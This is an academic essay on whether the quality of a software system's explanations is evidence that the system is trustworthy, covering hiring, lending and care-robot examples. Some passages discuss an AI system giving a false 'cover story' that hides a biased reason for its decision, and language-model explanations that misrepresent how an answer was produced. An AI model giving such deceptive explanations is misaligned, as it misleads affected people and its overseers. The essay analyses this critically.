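# Explanation quality as evidence that a software system is trustworthy

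## Trust, trustworthiness and explanations of software

Software ranks job applicants, scores borrowers and advises courts on defendants. Much of it is opaque, meaning that even the people who programmed it cannot follow how it gets from an input to a result. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable, and its researchers have often justified this work by appealing to trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected a dozen quotations from the literature that tie explanations more or less directly to greater trust, and five more cautious ones that speak of an appropriate level of trust. The cautious five are closer to the real issue, because more trust is worth having only where the system deserves it. The important question is therefore when a good explanation is evidence that a system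 is trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a system. Most definitions also specify the circumstances. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) places it in situations of uncertainty, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) illustrate the condition with a loan officer who uses a computed credit score. The officer trusts the score only if they see that it could be wrong and that a default would do harm. Someone who already knows the answer and consults the system only as a formality is not trusting it. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) concludes that a person who understood all the inner workings of a system would no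 longer need to trust it, because they would know how it works. This fits poorly with the usual case for explanation. Real explanations rarely give such a full understanding, so trust remains an issue even after people receive one.

People also trust a system to do some particular thing, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. A contract can be as narrow as "do not discriminate by race", and a hospital may trust a system under one contract but not another. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from psychological work by Malle and Ullman, who found that ordinary people distinguish performance trust (in a system's reliability and capability) from moral trust (in its sincerity and ethics). Two systems therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of trustworthiness.

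Many philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys candidates for this "extra factor", including goodwill and commitment. A patient can feel betrayed by a negligent doctor, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a car that fails to start. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever be more like the doctor than the car. We can assess the value of an explanation without settling that dispute if we treat trust simply as willingness to rely.

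Trustworthiness is the property of a system that makes trust in it warranted, and accounts differ on what it requires. For Jacovi and colleagues, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. *A Systematic Literature Review on Trust in the Software Ecosystem* (Hou and Jansen, 2022), which covers ordinary software such as packages and app stores, adopts a definition of trustworthiness as the probability that the trusted party will act as expected. Kästner and colleagues make trustworthiness relative to a person. On their definition, the system must work properly and the person must be in a position to believe with justification that it does. A new system for detecting cancer may therefore be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. AI ethics guidelines use the term more loosely. Reinhardt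 reviewed roughly a hundred of them and found no single principle that they all connect with trustworthiness, though between them they connect it with almost everything desirable.

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so each can occur without the other. Kästner and colleagues give an example of each case. In their example of unwarranted trust, a judge puts great trust in a system that assesses defendants, but the system is racist and the defendants are harmed by the judge's mistake. In their example of failed trust, an elderly driver who is suspicious of new technology does not trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works very reliably, which shows that even knowledge of a good record may not produce trust. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes the same two errors among developers who work with AI agents, where misplaced trust can cause technical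 and organisational harm and too little trust forfeits gains in productivity. The judge's case is a counterexample to the claim, which Hou and Jansen repeat from earlier literature, that trust cannot exist without a high level of trustworthiness.

Jacovi and colleagues use "unwarranted" more strictly, for any trust that is not caused by the system's trustworthiness. They imagine a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. If someone secretly damaged the model's ability to predict, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model just as much. That trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent and never disappoints the user. By the same test, trust based on an explanation is warranted only if the user would have trusted the system less had it been worse.

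Researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness when they measure them. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the field conflates the two. Questionnaires and counts of how often people follow a system's advice measure what users feel or do, not whether the system deserves their trust. Results vary on whether explanations raise trust, and an experiment in which they did would not show whether they helped users.

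### What an explanation of a system is

Here, an explanation is information that someone or something provides to make a system's output or behaviour understood. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared several earlier definitions and assembled the parts of an explanation: a thing to explain, a means of explaining it, a recipient, a context and a goal. In their running example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later gets a notification on his phone that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The phone app explains the machine's behaviour. The explainer may also be the machine itself, and *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows it to be a human expert.

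According to the same 2019 work, a system is explainable only in some respect and to some group of people. The notification that satisfies Bob is of little use to a technician who has to find out why the cleaning cycle overran. A vendor who describes a product only as "explainable" therefore leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation concerns how the system behaves across its inputs. Durán and Pozzi retell a local case in which a program classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as a low earner although he had 14,000 dollars in capital gains. This was surprising because few people with gains that large have low incomes. An analysis of the inputs traced the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country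 of origin. If the analysis is right, it removes the suspicion that this decision was based on his ethnicity or origin. Anyone who takes it as reassurance about how the program treats other men from Vietnam is extrapolating.

Four kinds of explanation recur in the literature. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. LIME, a widely known attribution method, fits a simple model around a single prediction. In Durán and Pozzi's example, a system has diagnosed a patient with flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the result, such as how much higher an applicant's income would have had to be for a bank's system to approve the loan. Concept-based explanations give the influence of concepts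 that people already have, such as stripes, instead of raw inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. Finally, a language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, either after the answer or as written-out working before it, known as chain of thought. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that such explanations can be coherent and still misrepresent the process that produced the answer.

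That warning applies beyond language models. Many explanations are post hoc, which in XAI usually means that a separate method produces them afterward, rather than their being read directly from the system's own workings. That method can be wrong about the system. (Leue and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any explanation that comes after the event.) Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what led to the output, and comprehensibility is the degree to which the intended person can understand it. An explanation can be high in one and low in the other.

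Leue and colleagues make fidelity part of the definition of an explanation. In their final version, only "provably correct" information that measurably helps the recipient counts as an explanation, so a false account does not. This is a reasonable requirement for an engineering standard. It is less helpful to a loan applicant who wants to know what to conclude from an account that nobody has checked, which is the more common situation.

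### Two claims about good explanations

Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, describe how people justify deploying an AI system by arguing that it is trustworthy because it is explainable. They find this argument questionable, since explanations can mislead and, even in the best case, explainability does not imply trustworthiness. The phrase "trustworthy because it is explainable" can express two different claims, which need different kinds of support.

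The constitutive claim is that giving good explanations is part of being trustworthy. *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, 2017) lists accurate explanation, alongside competence, among the conditions a system must meet to be fully trustworthy. The evidential claim is that good explanations are a sign that the system has other good properties, such as fairness, safety or reliability. On this view, an explanation is valuable for what it indicates about the system, just as a test report or an auditor's visit is.

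A system could be accurate, fair and safe without ever explaining anything. If the constitutive claim is true, such a system is not fully trustworthy, and no amount of successful testing can change that. If only the evidential claim is true, the lack of explanations doesn't make the system less trustworthy. Its users have one less source of evidence about it, though they may have better ones.

The two claims call for different objections. The constitutive claim is about what trust demands, so data about bad systems with good explanations would not count against it. Baron objects to it in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, arguing that some notions of trust require explainability but are not appropriate for AI, and that the appropriate ones do not require it. Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system as a proper object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides largely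 with Baron, whose position is that a sound inductive basis can make trust in an unexplainable system appropriate. The evidential claim can be tested empirically, by finding out how often sound and unsound systems come with good explanations.

The constitutive claim, that a trustworthy system must explain itself well, does not imply that a system that explains itself well is trustworthy. It is easy to draw that conclusion, but doing so treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Even if the constitutive claim is correct, a good explanation meets only one requirement and does not show that the system meets others, such as competence. To infer more from the explanation, a person also needs the evidential claim, that a good explanation is evidence of trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues' account connects the two claims in another way. It makes a person's justification a condition of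 the system's trustworthiness to that person, so an explanation that supplies good evidence also helps to make the system trustworthy.

How much an explanation indicates is a matter of degree, and probability theory has a standard measure for it, the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim at issue, say that a hiring system treats applicants fairly, and let E be the observation that it has given an explanation of a certain quality. Then

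Evidential strength = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if the claim is true and P(E | not-H) its probability if the claim is false. In words, the ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation has no bearing on it. The ratio is also the factor by which a reasonable person's odds on the claim should change: the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

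The strength of a good explanation as evidence that a system is fair depends on how likely a fair system would be to explain itself that well, divided by how likely an unfair system would be to do so. People tend to leave out the second probability, but the first establishes nothing on its own. The ratio also applies only to a particular claim, so one explanation may be strong evidence of fairness and no evidence of safety. It depends, too, on what the person already knows. If they have a thorough test record, both probabilities have to take it into account, and an explanation that would have persuaded someone without it may add little.

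Evidential strength differs slightly from the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues. They note that polished interfaces and good models tend to go together, because well-funded projects can afford both. A polished interface can therefore have a ratio somewhat above 1 and be weak evidence of a good model, even though damaging the model would not reduce trust based on the interface. Similarly, if it is mainly careful developers who provide explanations, the mere presence of an explanation may be weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, whatever the explanation contains, until careless developers learn to provide them too.

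The literature contains three main views on the value of explanations. Baum and colleagues hold that a trustworthy system must act for permissible reasons and report them accurately. Others, including Kästner and colleagues, want explanations that let people assess the system for themselves. Defenders of computational reliabilism, whom Durán and Pozzi contrast with advocates of transparency, base trust on testing and other signs of reliability and accept that the system stays opaque. The three camps disagree about whether explaining is part of trustworthiness or only a sign of it, and about how much an explanation adds once a system has a good test record. They also disagree about whether anyone can check an explanation against the system it describes, and whether the people who receive explanations can use them to tell sound systems from unsound ones.

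## The view that a trustworthy system acts for permissible reasons and reports them truly

Baum and colleagues defend the constitutive claim in a five-page workshop paper from 2017. They turn what we expect of trustworthy people into conditions that software should meet.

### From trustworthy people to trustworthy software

Kant described a merchant who deals honestly with his customers to protect his reputation. His customers can rely on him to be honest, but according to Baum and colleagues he is not trustworthy, because he acts from self-interest rather than goodwill or any moral consideration. A trustworthy person does what we entrusted to them and does it for the right reasons.

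In their other example, you promise to help a friend move and then don't show up. She may stop trusting you, but you might prevent that by explaining that you meant to come and had to take your father to the hospital. A made-up excuse might also win back her trust, but an explanation adds to your trustworthiness only if it is true.

By analogy, Baum and colleagues count a system as fully trustworthy if and only if:

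1. it is generally competent at the job people give it,
2. its reasons for acting are permissible,
3. it can explain what it did by citing those reasons, and
4. the explanations it gives are accurate.

Baum and colleagues meant to exclude the merchant, but their four conditions can admit him. Wanting a good reputation violates no moral requirement, so his reason is permissible. If he is also a competent merchant and openly admits why he is honest, he meets all four conditions. He qualifies because Baum and colleagues switch from "right" reasons to "permissible" ones without comment.

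The merchant is worrying because he might cheat if he were sure that nobody would find out. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) describes a behavioural test for a similar weakness in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error with rewards. The test measures whether an agent still helps when helping reduces its reward more. An agent that keeps helping may just be inflexible, so the experimenters also need to see how it responds to reduced rewards when nothing moral is at stake.

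Schmidt, one of the 2017 paper's three authors, has since given an account that does exclude the merchant. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), she says that a system is trustworthy for a user only if it has the same goal as the user and is competent in pursuing it, using the information that matters in the context. The merchant's goal is his reputation, not fair dealing for his customers. Schmidt does not list explanation as a further condition of trustworthiness here, but she says that a user trusts reasonably only if the user is in a position to know that the system is trustworthy. An explanation could help the user know this, which makes her account closer to the evidential claim than to the constitutive one.

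### The rejected applicant

The main case in the 2017 paper is a bank's automated hiring system that ranks a young black woman last. She wants to know whether the decision was fair, and only some kinds of explanation would help her find out.

The bank could give her a complete record of the artificial neurons in the system's network and the signals that passed between them. The record would be a true causal explanation, but useless to her, because nothing in it refers to experience, qualifications or race in a form she could recognise. She needs a rationalizing explanation, which cites the system's goals and the information it used to pursue them. If the goal was to sort applicants by qualification, and the information was that she lacked the required work experience, she can see that the decision was permissible. This explanation is still causal, since the goals and information must really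 have produced the ranking, but she can evaluate it.

If the system ranked her last because it is biased against people of colour, but cites her lack of experience, which had no influence on the result, its explanation is a cover story. This is worse than an accurate explanation that reveals the bias. In both cases the system fails to act for permissible reasons, but with the cover story it also reports its reasons falsely.

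There is also a practical reason why the true account should reduce trust less. If a system always reports its actual reasons, an acceptable explanation of another decision shows that the system made it for acceptable reasons. The admission of bias discredits this ranking, but people can still check the others. Baum and colleagues add that the applicant can use an accurate explanation to limit the harm to her, and that engineers can use it to repair the system. If a system instead gives acceptable explanations whatever its reasons were, such an explanation is as probable after an unfair decision as after a fair one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If people discover that one such explanation is false, they therefore have reason to discount every other explanation from the same system.

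All of this assumes that someone exposes the cover story. Baum and colleagues write sometimes of the applicant's trust and sometimes of the machine's trustworthiness, but she may keep trusting a machine that is not trustworthy if its cover story goes undetected, whereas a candid admission lowers her trust immediately. A company that cares only about being trusted would therefore do better with the cover story. Researchers have since tested language models for such cover stories, but the argument does not depend on how common they are.

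Baum and colleagues then define three dimensions on which to judge an explanation:

- Accuracy, their word for fidelity: a rationalizing explanation is accurate just in case the goals and information it cites really did produce the action.
- Permissibility: an explanation counts as permissible exactly when the action, explained in that way, breaks no moral or practical requirement. The practical requirements come from the purpose of the system. A hiring system that ranked people by the length of their CVs might wrong nobody, but it would be bad at finding good employees.
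- Graspability, or comprehensibility: an explanation is graspable for a person if and only if it uses only concepts that the person can grasp. A system might choose the ideal employee because she has "blagh", a property that no human has a concept of. The explanation would be accurate and nobody would understand it.

An ideally trustworthy system gives explanations that meet all three standards. Two of the definitions are incomplete. A list of forty thousand comparisons between work histories uses only familiar concepts, so it counts as graspable, though nobody could take it in. And the definition of accuracy doesn't specify how much of the truth an explanation must include. If the applicant's inexperience and her race both lowered her rank, an explanation that cites only her inexperience would name a real cause of the result but mislead her as badly as the cover story.

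### Two challenges and a proposed mechanism

To show what makes learned systems harder to explain, Baum and colleagues use a program that sorts whole numbers. Given the list [3, 5, 0], the program returns [0, 3, 5]. Its goal is easy to state exactly: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and none may be smaller than the one before it. A programmer can also follow the steps, because each one corresponds to a concept such as comparing two numbers.

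Nobody can state the goal of a hiring system precisely enough to specify which output should follow from which input. "Choose the best applicant," for example, doesn't specify this. Developers train the system in the hope that it will learn its own conception of a good applicant, and they cannot be sure which conception it learned. The Permissibility-Accuracy Challenge is to find out whether the goals and information that actually produced a decision are permissible, not just whether some permissible explanation fits it.

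The Graspability-Accuracy Challenge arises because an accurate record of a neural network's processing consists of steps that don't correspond to any concepts people use. Someone can easily make up an explanation in familiar terms, but it is difficult to find one that is also true.

In the proposed mechanism, a rationalizing explanation is formally a pair E = ⟨G, Λ⟩, where G is a set of goals and Λ is the information that determines how to achieve them. Each explanation also relies on a model that supplies its concepts.

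The Confabulator has access only to inputs and outputs, from which it makes up candidate explanations in concepts that people can understand. It may be a group of human experts, a separate program or part of the system itself. For the sorting program, it might produce two candidates with the same goal, one citing 0 < 3 and 3 < 5 and the other citing 0 < 3 and 5 > 3. Either would be true of the program only by luck, because the Confabulator has no information about what happened inside. It might even get the goal wrong. If every list it received was in descending order, like [5, 3, 0], a program that merely reverses lists would have given the same outputs.

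Baum and colleagues use the term "explanatory underdetermination" for cases where several mutually exclusive explanations fit the same series of inputs and outputs. More testing rules out some of these explanations. For example, the list [3, 5, 0] distinguishes sorting from reversing, because sorting it gives [0, 3, 5] and reversing it gives [0, 5, 3]. But no list distinguishes a sorting program that uses "less than" from one that uses "greater than", because both sort every list correctly.

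Hiring systems can present the same problem with higher stakes. One might mark down applicants from certain postcodes because it treats those postcodes as a sign of a long commute, which is a permissible reason, or as a sign of race, which is not. If the postcode is the only information the system has, both explanations may fit every ranking it could produce.

The Extractor retrieves what Baum and colleagues call the Actual Explanation from inside the system, for example a record of the processing that preceded the output. The Actual Explanation is accurate, but people probably can't understand it. The Matchmaker then compares it with the Confabulator's candidates and outputs one of them as the Best Explanation. The Matchmaker must follow two principles. Under (Im)permissibility Preservation, the Best Explanation is permissible if and only if the Actual Explanation is. Under Explanatory Equivalence,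 the Best Explanation can explain any output that the Actual Explanation can explain, given the same input.

People can also use the mechanism to answer specific questions. For example, an applicant who suspects racial bias could have the Confabulator make up explanations that involve it, and the Matchmaker would check whether any of them matches what the Extractor found.

The two principles together do not guarantee accuracy as the same paper defines it. Suppose the sorting program uses "greater than" at every step. An explanation in terms of "less than" is equally permissible and accounts for every output, so the Matchmaker may return it even though it is false of the program. Such a substitution is harmless in sorting but might not be in hiring. Baum and colleagues claim only accuracy "or something close enough", and they omit their account of how close is enough.

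(Im)permissibility Preservation is also difficult to satisfy, because the Matchmaker must reliably track whether an explanation that no human can grasp is permissible. That is most of the original problem, and Baum and colleagues describe the Matchmaker only as a black box. If someone did build one, the applicant might reasonably ask for its assessment of fairness and do without the explanation.

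### A care robot that filters its options

If a trained system's reasons are so hard to recover, engineers could instead build the reasons in. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, try this with an imaginary hospital care robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms. Moving along the hallways drains its battery, and at each decision it can either answer a request or charge.

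An ordinary design would give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and have the robot choose the option with the highest expected utility. Baum, Hermanns and Speith object with a case in which a patient needs resuscitation now, and the robot has enough power to do it but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. If further emergencies are likely enough, charging has the higher expected utility. At least some ethicists would say the robot must help the patient anyway. People who watched it leave a dying patient to charge would not come to trust it.

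They therefore add moral principles that override the pursuit of utility. Each principle is a function from a state of the world to a set of permitted options. Where principles of different rank apply, the highest-ranked decide, and where several of equal rank apply, the robot may do only what all of them permit. The result is what they call a deontic filter, "deontic" meaning that it concerns what ought to be done. For the care robot it could look like this:

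| State of the world | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| The task behind the request has high priority | {answer} |
| The task has low priority, and the battery is too low to serve it and then return to the charging station | {charge} |
| Any other state | {answer, charge} |

The robot applies the filter first. In the resuscitation case, the filter leaves only {answer}, so the expected utility of charging no longer matters. If someone asks for a glass of water and the battery is full, both options remain, and the robot chooses the one with higher expected utility, breaking ties at random.

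But the filter requires the task's priority, which the robot's designers withhold because patients who could set it might mark every request as urgent. The robot has only probabilities for what a request might be. The principles are objective, meaning they determine what ought to be done from the facts, regardless of what the agent knows, so the filter cannot run under uncertainty without modification.

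Baum, Hermanns and Speith replace it with a graph of weighted arguments that the robot constructs. The robot forms an argument for each principle that applies in each state of the world compatible with its information. An argument's strength is the probability of the state multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each option, the robot adds the strengths of all the arguments in favour of it to its expected utility. It then performs the option with the highest total.

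To see what this changes, suppose the battery is low, as in the second row of the table, and the chance of an emergency is 10%. Suppose also that the principle about emergencies has importance 10 and the principle about the battery has importance 3. Answering then gets a strength of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and charging gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot goes to charge, and in one case out of ten it leaves a patient who needed urgent help. It would answer only if the chance of an emergency were above 3/13, or about 23%.

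Baum, Hermanns and Speith accept that nobody could verify that such a robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope, but they hold that its behaviour will always be justifiable. Designers could give the emergency principle infinite importance, but then any chance of an emergency would outweigh everything else, and the robot would answer every request until its battery ran out. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they think people should demand hard guarantees even if the system sometimes stops working as a result.

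In return, the framework is supposed to provide explanations with little extra work. The robot stores a graph of the considerations that led to its decision, in this case that the request was probably minor and that the battery was too low to serve it and get back. This is an advantage over the 2017 mechanism because no Confabulator has to guess the reasons, though the framework doesn't yet show how to turn a graph into an explanation that a patient could use. The robot also has to actually use the graph to make its decisions. Baum, Hermanns and Speith concede in a footnote that if the decision-making component is a black box, someone would have to construct the graph in hindsight, and it might then fail to reflect the true reasons.

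Later versions combine explicit moral rules with a learning system. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. One rule requires it to wait if a person is on the bridge, and a higher-ranked rule requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If it cannot do both, only the rescue rule is binding, and a "shield" blocks every action that is not part of a rescue. When the agent does something wrong, a judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent revises its rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the same approach. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend it to agents of almost any design and illustrate it with a language model that works as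 a therapist. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, the language model chooses among them, and a guard enforces the limits. They report proof-of-concept implementations for reinforcement learning and language models.

A system that uses rules to filter a learned component's actions can accurately explain why it ruled an action out, because the rule it cites is the one that excluded the action. It cannot explain in the same way why the learned component preferred one permitted action to another. This matters in hiring, where the reason for ranking an applicant last can make the ranking discriminatory. A filter that checks only the action would allow it, since somebody has to be last and ranking an applicant there is not wrong in itself.

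### What permissibility is a property of

The 2017 paper applies the word "permissible" to reasons, actions and explanations. By its definition, the cover story in the hiring case is a permissible explanation, because ranking an applicant last for lack of experience violates no requirement, while the candid admission of bias is an impermissible one. Yet anyone who wants to know what happened would call the admission the better explanation. Accuracy and ease of understanding are qualities of the explanation itself, whereas permissibility is a quality the action would have if the explanation were true. Permissibility therefore does not make an explanation that might be false any better.

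Baum and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote. They point out that the same action can have several descriptions, so strictly an explanation is permissible if the action violates no requirement under a description that matches the explanation. Jahn and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which one movement is at once moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Similarly, the hiring system both ranked an applicant last and discriminated against her. Her complaint is about the discrimination, which an explanation that mentions only her experience leaves out.

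The care robot complicates things further because Baum, Hermanns and Speith attach permissibility to options, regardless of what the robot knows. If the robot goes off to charge and the request turns out to have been an emergency, the option was impermissible even though there was nothing wrong with the robot's reasons. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues say that an action has internal justification if the reasons available to the agent favour it, and external justification if the reasons that there really are favour it. The robot's decision had only internal justification.

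Even a perfect explanation of the robot's reasons can show only internal justification, because it contains only the information available to the robot. External justification also depends on facts about the patient, which someone has to find out separately. Later authors replaced permissibility as a criterion with assessability, which requires only that an explanation let someone judge whether a given desideratum is met.

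### Whether learned systems have reasons

This view presupposes that systems act for reasons, which some philosophers deny. According to *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), whoever gives a reason explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. The article argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions, so causal explanations are a better fit. It adds that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on systems too much. *Decision makers without reasons* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht, similarly argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute reasons to AI systems.

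A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts, whether or not it is true. A normative reason is a fact that favours the action. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a person who eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron. The belief gives the person a motivating reason but no normative one. For software they propose a deflationary reading, on which a system's motivating reasons are whatever information plays a certain role in determining its output, so the system need not be aware of anything. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also defend explaining outputs by a system's practical reasons. Their argument starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they are useful.

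The 2022 paper also describes a case in which reasons seem to give people something that other explanations leave out. Herbert, a human resources manager, would shortlist an applicant called April, but the system recommends against her. Suppose he learns only that the system would have recommended her if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still can't tell whether the bribe cancels the value of the Yale degree or counts against April in its own right, and he might agree with only one of these. To resolve his disagreement with the system, he needs to know what role the bribe played. This is a good argument for explanations that give the roles of facts, but it doesn't require the system to have concerns or beliefs in any richer sense.

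The deflationary reading is hard to reconcile with the demand for accuracy. Baum, Mantel and colleagues allow that some systems may contain no decision process of the relevant kind. For these, they say, we can produce good enough explanations from the outside by interpreting the system's systematic behaviour. They also suggest approximating a complex system with a simpler one that gives similar recommendations for similar inputs. But the Confabulator also produces explanations that only have to fit behaviour. If a system's reasons are just its dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs, then any two explanations that fit all of its behaviour are equally accurate, including the innocent and the racist accounts of the postcodes. For the 2017 view to hold, some fact about the inside of the system must make one of those accounts false.

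*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the same choice in an older debate about people. Davidson wanted to work out someone's beliefs and desires from their behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about them. Chalmers observes that purely behavioural programmes have gradually fallen out of favour, and he wants to interpret AI systems by their internal computations. He avoids the dispute about minds by using broader notions of goal and representation, under which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. The difference between representing something and having it as a goal matters morally. For example, a system can represent that members of some group are often denied loans without aiming for that outcome.

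Researchers can recover some of a system's internal information. Chalmers describes experiments on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could read from its internal activity which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activity to represent a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is more or less what an Extractor and a Matchmaker would have to do together, since the result is in familiar concepts and the information demonstrably affects the output. The method finds only what researchers decide in advance to look for, so it would suit an applicant who suspects a particular bias better than one who simply asks why. Such work has also focused on what systems represent and much less on their goals. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) instead interprets single neurons as reasons, according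 to how strongly each responds in every situation to which the network applies.

Goals may be the harder part of a rationalizing explanation to establish. The philosopher Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals and that supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, does not. Many hiring systems could well be trained by supervised learning. If Butlin is right, an explanation that such a system "aimed to find the most qualified applicant" describes its developers' aim. The case that language models act for reasons may be stronger. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines whether these models have internal representations and dispositions to act. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. Its standard is weak, requiring only that an agent would recognise a sufficient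 reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least one alternative scenario, so a model could meet it and still have ranked this applicant last because of her race.

Researchers in machine ethics, who design moral constraints for software, can set much of this aside. In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) answers the objection that machines are not moral agents by arguing that it is enough if their behaviour becomes more morally desirable. Jahn and colleagues likewise treat their systems only "as if" they were moral agents. Baum and colleagues can't use this reply for the 2017 conditions, because those concern both the behaviour and the reasons behind it.

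The deflationary reading seems good enough for the hiring case, provided it refers to internal causes and not just behaviour. The applicant needs to know whether information about her race influenced the ranking, and that causal question has an answer even if the system has no mind. The objection to cover stories still applies. The comparison with Kant's merchant fits less well, because it was about goodwill, and on this reading nothing in the system could count as goodwill.

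### Who vouches for the explanation generator

Baum and colleagues end by asking, in a footnote, how we can be certain that the components of the mechanism are themselves trustworthy, but they offer no answer.

The three components require different amounts of trust. The Confabulator requires little because it only supplies candidate explanations, and a bad candidate does no harm if the Matchmaker rejects it. But it must be thorough, because the Matchmaker cannot find racial bias if the Confabulator never proposes it. The Extractor's basic task is fairly mechanical when the system is software, since a computer can log its own processing. Nearly everything depends on the Matchmaker, which has to connect a log that nobody understands to an explanation the applicant can understand. If it favours innocent explanations, the mechanism will certify false ones as accurate.

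To be fully trustworthy under the 2017 conditions, the Matchmaker would have to explain its own choices accurately and in terms people can grasp. Those explanations would need a generator too, which would have to explain its own choices, and so on without end. The obvious way to stop the regress is to ask less of the Matchmaker than of the hiring system, and to accept it because it has matched correctly in cases where people already knew the real reasons, much as people accept a sorting program because it has sorted correctly. Its users would then be trusting an opaque component on its record, so they would need an argument for why a good record is not enough for the hiring system. The best available argument is probably that people sometimes know the correct match, whereas there may be no agreed list of the best applicants.

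Building the reasons into the system, as with the care robot and its successors, avoids the need for a Matchmaker, but people still have to vouch for the information and rules it relies on. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues assume that the agent correctly observes the morally relevant facts, such as whether someone is drowning, and starts with a list of movements that count as a rescue. In a real system, a learned component would probably have to supply both. If that component mistook a swimmer for a drowning person, the explanation would state the rule correctly but the facts wrongly. The rules come from the judge, whom Jahn and colleagues call the Moral Advisor and treat as the ultimate authority on what is permissible. They suggest that a user, an expert committee or a publicly agreed constitution could fill this role.

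## The view that explanations should let people judge the system themselves

A person can judge whether a system works well without first settling whether it acts for reasons. Kästner and colleagues build their account of trustworthiness around that person's position. On their definition, a system is trustworthy for someone in a given setting exactly when two conditions hold:

(a) the system works properly in that setting, and

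(b) that person, if they came to believe this, would be justified in doing so.

Condition (b) is hypothetical, so the person need not have an opinion about the system yet. "Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written specification. A hiring system has to be fair to count as working properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

Explanations matter because of condition (b). People who understand a system are often better placed to form justified beliefs about how well it works, and accurate explanations can give them that understanding. Kästner and colleagues' claim is about justification, not psychology, so an experiment in which explanations failed to make people more confident would not refute it. Their argument also allows for other kinds of justification, which designers can supply "alongside their system". A thorough test report, for example, might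 justify people's beliefs as well as an explanation would.

Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, roughly one that depends on what is accessible from the person's own point of view. Suppose a hiring system ranks candidates fairly but invents a plausible story about each ranking, and the recruiter cannot find out. The recruiter may then be justified in believing that the system works properly, and the belief is true of the rankings. The 2017 conditions would exclude this system because its explanations are false. Kästner and colleagues can exclude it only by counting honest explanations as part of working properly, which their vague phrase permits but does not require.

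### Why build for trustworthiness before trust

A vendor may want people to trust its product regardless of its quality, while society wants people to trust the technologies that deserve it. An explanation that reveals a fault therefore serves society, even though it disappoints the vendor. Kästner and colleagues give the discovery of faults as one reason explanations often fail to raise trust. They add that some people already trust a system as much as they can, and that others cannot understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

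They argue that designers should give trustworthiness priority over trust. Their practical reason is that designers can make a system work properly and give users grounds for believing that it does, but have much less influence over whether users trust it. Trust also depends on advertising, the user's preconceptions and what the user's friends think.

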